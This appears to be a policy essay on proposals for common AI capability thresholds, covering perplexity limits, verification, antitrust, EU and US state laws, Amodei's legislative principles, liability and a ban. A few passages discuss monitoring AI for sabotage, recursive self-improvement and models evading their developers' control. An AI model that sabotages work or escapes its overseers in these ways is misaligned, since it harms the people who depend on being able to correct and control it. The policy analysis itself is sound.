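On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on successive capability thresholds and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. It also wants limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could change as safety methods improve. To explain why developers should act together, the company said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable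 standards.

As a common measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model text that it has not trained on, and records the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. If $p_t$ is that probability for token $t$, and the text has $N$ tokens, the logarithm of the perplexity is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t.$$

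A lower $L$ means better predictions. The table lists scores from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Jakub Pachocki, and from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Assuming natural logarithms, the third column converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

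| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in ability, and Pachocki expects more such changes in the last row's range. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. A capability threshold protects people only from dangers that somebody thought to test for. The best argument for a perplexity limit is that it would make developers stop and look for new ones.

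Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power as a measure, because developers keep getting more from the same computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from a METR employee making this point. Mowshowitz, a blogger, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and near that floor a tiny improvement may bring a large gain in ability. The measure also doesn't capture progress after pretraining. A model that reasons step by step can do far more than the same model answering immediately, but its perplexity is no lower. A developer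 at the limit could therefore make its product much more dangerous without lowering the model's perplexity.

Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but a company close to a perplexity limit would benefit from a worse score, and could get one by choosing a text that is hard to predict. An outside tester would have to choose the text, keep it secret, and correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

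OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the current monitoring method, which is to read a model's written reasoning. Neither he nor OpenAI says how good the successor must be. A usable standard might require monitors to catch 99 of every 100 acts of sabotage that testers plant, even when the model knows how the monitors work. This standard would address loss of control more than biological risk, since a model can be easy to monitor and still give a novice good advice about viruses.

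OpenAI has not proposed a number for the first limit, a body to check the scores, or a penalty for crossing the limit. Until developers agree on these, the proposal barely changes their incentives. A common measure might be enough to help a company coordinate with rivals it believes want to stop, but a company that expects to profit by going ahead can still do so.

### Promises that depend on rivals

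A developer could promise to hold back a dangerous model for as long as its rivals hold back theirs. This is easier to accept than the unconditional pledge that Anthropic dropped, because no company has to stand aside while its competitors take its customers. But each company then has a reason to cheat in secret. In the two-developer game, both earn 4 by holding back, and one that cheats unnoticed earns 6. If the other discovers the cheating with probability $v$ and releases its own model in response, the cheat earns 3 in that case. Keeping the promise pays at least as well when

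$$4 \ge 6 - 3v, \qquad \text{or} \qquad v \ge \frac{2}{3}.$$

Everyone can see a public release, but a company can hide that its model has crossed a threshold, that its safeguards are weak, or that its staff are already using the model to build the next one. Verification is therefore crucial, and a leading proposal is to use embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026, and the company has since begun working with such evaluators. He now wants the law to require them at every frontier company. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the plan, he bases it on bank supervision, and the evaluators could be government staff or licensed private organisations.

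An evaluator who sees everything but reports only to the host company does little to support a conditional promise, because rivals learn nothing. The evaluator could instead publish a short verdict, such as whether the model is over a shared threshold and whether its safeguards passed an agreed test. Rivals would then learn what they need to know without finding out how the model works. Companies will still worry about trade secrets, so "employee-like" access may be narrower in practice than it sounds.

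Hot Air also objects that nobody outside the frontier companies has the expertise for such work. This is overstated, since AISI found unauthorised attacks by Astra that OpenAI's own tests had not triggered. But few people are qualified, and an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company may be reluctant to annoy it. Rotating evaluators between companies and paying them from a common fund would help.

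### Whether the companies may agree

An agreement among competitors to withhold products resembles a cartel. The Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement simply to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. Customers who lost money can sue for three times their damages.

A safety motive doesn't necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the court held that a defendant can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A pact among AI developers would face a similar objection, because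 its whole rationale is that competition makes releases dangerous.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Working together on test methods is fairly safe, and so is lobbying together for a law. A standard is safer when any developer can help write it and each decides for itself whether to follow it. A private agreement among three companies to postpone their launches until spring would be much riskier. Companies can ask the Justice Department how it views a planned agreement before they sign, but customers can still sue regardless of its answer.

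Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting to reassure the public, The Free Press Journal reports. His examples support that, since a company can hire an auditor or write a safety case before a large training run without its rivals' consent. But neither step requires a rival to hold anything back, and the legal difficulty begins with steps that do.

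Antitrust law also protects people here, because the leading companies could use a safety pact to keep prices high or newcomers out. An exemption should therefore cover only public agreements about named dangers, and exclude discussion of prices. A law that sets the same limit for every company largely avoids the problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other.

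### What the laws in force require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined.

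Under the Code, a developer writes acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. These are normally measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and the developer must allow a margin of safety. It may go ahead with development or release only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Seoul commitments are similar, and the developer still chooses the criteria, but under the Code it must explain them to the European Commission's AI Office, which can disagree.

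The Code also lets a developer do less testing, and skip independent outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This is stricter than a marginal-risk clause because the earlier model's own risk must be acceptable, and the developer must know its design, abilities and safeguards well. Usually a developer knows that much only about its own models, so a rival's careless release doesn't qualify as the standard of comparison.

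California's SB 53, which makes large developers follow their published frameworks, is mainly a transparency law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that people can already get from sources other than AI models, so a developer can't excuse its model's output by showing that a rival's model provides the same information.

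California's SB 53 doesn't forbid developers to create a catastrophic risk. Each developer sets its own thresholds and decides what happens at each one, and it may weaken them if it publishes the change and its reasons. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that prohibition and follows California's approach. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

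| Law | Who sets the threshold | Who can block a release | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, subject to review by the AI Office | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

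The European and California fines differ greatly in how much they deter. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, and holding back a model for two months would cost it 5% of its revenue in that period, or about $420 million. A European fine could reach $1.5 billion, so the developer would expect to lose money by breaking the rule if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 28%. A $1 million fine under the California law equals about ten minutes of its revenue, and even a dozen such fines would cost far less than the delay.

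The California law relies more on public exposure than on fines. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of violating the law over GPT-5.3-Codex only because the state had made a voluntary framework legally binding. Illinois has an audit law, and audits should make such accusations easier to settle because auditors can examine records that watchdog groups never see. But if a framework has a loophole and a developer uses it, even an honest audit will confirm that the developer complied with the framework.

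### Federal steps, and the limits of a voluntary accord

The US government has relied mostly on cooperation. President Trump issued an executive order in June 2026 on reviewing models before release, and the White House's reviews for cyber risk are voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

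The accord has no legal force and doesn't set a common threshold. A signatory that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. His displeasure could matter to a company that wants government contracts, but he says he opposes slowing AI down. An external auditor's report could still help by giving rivals part of the information they need to act on a conditional promise.

Congress may now go further. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have said they will make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, who teaches public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto whatever they pass and sees little chance of enough Republican votes to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy, another academic Stanton interviewed, thinks some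 Republicans may cooperate on safety.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published an outline for legislation on 30 November, the same day as OpenAI's proposal. Its first principle is that developers should assess a frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally, and should disclose serious incidents. Under the second, government agencies or licensed organisations would test each model, and the government could block its release or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The third would require embedded evaluators. The fourth would impose a waiting period before developers could use a new model to help build its successors, and the fifth would regulate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

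The fifth principle gives intolerable-risk thresholds the most support. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each, then block any model that passed a threshold without those safeguards. Amodei suggests giving this role to the AI testing body within NIST, the American standards agency. Hot Air's summary adds that the agency could act before a model posed an imminent danger. In the two-developer game, the agency's power to block removes the choice to release such a model, so neither company has to trust the other, and both earn more than they would in a race. Stanton quotes Amodei's reason for wanting compulsion: "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

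The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. He proposes 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. There would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security research. This table shows how many generations of models a developer could produce in a year if each took a fixed time to build and the developer always waited before starting the next.

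| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait matters most when AI makes building new models very fast. Even if a model could produce its successor overnight, the wait would allow only about four generations a year. In practice, it would slow developers less than the table suggests, because staff could keep working with the older models.

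Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams. The table supports his point. If AI cut the building time from 120 days to 30, a developer with a 60-day wait would still produce about four generations a year, compared with three before. A fixed wait would also be the same length however much better each generation was. Amodei's fifth principle could address this, but only if the agency set its thresholds close enough together.

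Anthropic's own experimental 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, whereas the waits Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540. The difference is a fair measure of how much more delay a company will accept when its rivals must also wait.

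Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Depending on how long it lasts, this pause could cost Anthropic more than the training delay, because it keeps finished products off the market.

### Regulators who err, and companies that write the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The government's June order against Fable 5 shows the worry is reasonable, because Anthropic lost two products without learning exactly what it had done wrong. Amodei's answer is a "well-defined administrative process", but to be useful it would need published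 criteria, written reasons, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

The present system has more points of failure. Suppose that each of five developers has a one-in-ten chance of setting a threshold too loosely. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

A single regulator that was just as fallible would err 10% of the time, but when it did, all five developers would follow the same bad threshold, and even a cautious company would not be required to do better. Letting states and companies set stricter limits reduces that danger, and Amodei wants federal law to leave states largely free to set them.

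Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, doubt that case-by-case approval can work at all. According to Common Dreams, they argue that scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies would continue as before, but with official approval. The weaknesses of capability tests partly support this argument. A regulator could respond by requiring a wide safety margin and treating doubt as a reason to refuse, as OpenAI did at first with Astra. It would then block some harmless models and need enough political support to keep doing so.

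Le Pogam also fears that large companies will write rules only they can afford to follow. Compliance that costs $20 million a year is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. Whether they do depends on how the rules define "frontier". Hot Air carries a complaint that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress sets its compute threshold at $10^{25}$ training operations, the same as Europe's, although current frontier models use about 100 times as many. California and New York set theirs at $10^{26}$. Legislators could add a minimum revenue, as California did for its strictest duties, so that a small company would not need a large compliance department.

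Anthropic's lobbying gives more reason for suspicion than Amodei's essays do. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. Common Dreams describes the draft as overriding some state laws and letting the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei's fifth principle would explicitly allow the government to act earlier. Bullock agrees with many of the principles and suggests testing Anthropic by writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

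### Rivals that the law can't reach

Hot Air argues that Amodei's law would bind only American companies, while Chinese developers continue. It cites an index on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, scores 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra, released in September. One index can't establish how close the two models are, but the result suggests that a threshold enforced only in the United States would protect the world only for months.

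A country can still set conditions for companies that sell in its market, as the EU does for American and Chinese developers that offer their models there. Such conditions work much better for a closed model on a website than for weights that anyone can download. According to Stanton, Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with the restrictions on China that he had already called for in September. These measures could let American developers wait longer before releasing a model, but they wouldn't subject Chinese models to an American threshold. Only an agreement between the two governments could do that, and the new dialogue between the US and China has produced none so far. Altman likewise says international coordination is the task for which OpenAI most clearly needs the government.

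### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability leaves the release decision with the developer but makes it bear a larger share of the harm, called $k$ in the two-developer game. How much larger depends on the legal rule. Amodei supports existing law, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, and he doesn't think complying with an AI statute should protect a company from lawsuits. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster remains. If the disaster happens, the developer owes nothing under a fault-based rule, and the victims bear the loss. Strict liability would make the developer pay, so it would have to consider the remaining risk before release.

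A developer's published threshold could help victims prove fault. If a company wrote that it would not release a model without a certain safeguard and then released one anyway, a court could easily find it careless. This raises the legal risk of breaking a clear threshold, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the threshold vague, which is one argument for having a regulator write it.

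Compulsory insurance could cover some of the damages that exceed a company's assets. The American Price-Anderson Act requires operators of nuclear reactors to buy insurance and, after a serious accident at any plant, to contribute to a common fund. With a similar fund for AI, each developer would help pay for its rivals' disasters, so it would have a reason to report careless rivals. But sharing the cost would weaken each developer's incentive to prevent its own disasters, because one of five equal contributors would pay only a fifth of what the fund paid for a disaster it caused. Insurers could correct this by charging developers with weaker safeguards more, but they would need risk estimates that nobody can yet make with much confidence.

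### Whether only a ban would work

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think all of this is too little. Common Dreams quotes Sanders saying that someone racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

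A ban has one clear advantage over a threshold with safeguards, because a developer that has crossed the line can't argue that its filters make the model acceptable. Many of the disputed decisions of 2026 were about whether safeguards made a model acceptable. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason has some force against a long American pause. The second is his own assessment of the risk, and he heads a company that would lose most of its business under a ban.

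A ban would still need a threshold. Models already beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so a regulator would have to decide which abilities count, how to test them and how much doubt to allow. A model could help a novice make a virus long before it surpassed people in general. The temporary pause would cover that danger until Congress passed its comprehensive rules, in which it would have to specify which of the less capable models a company may release.
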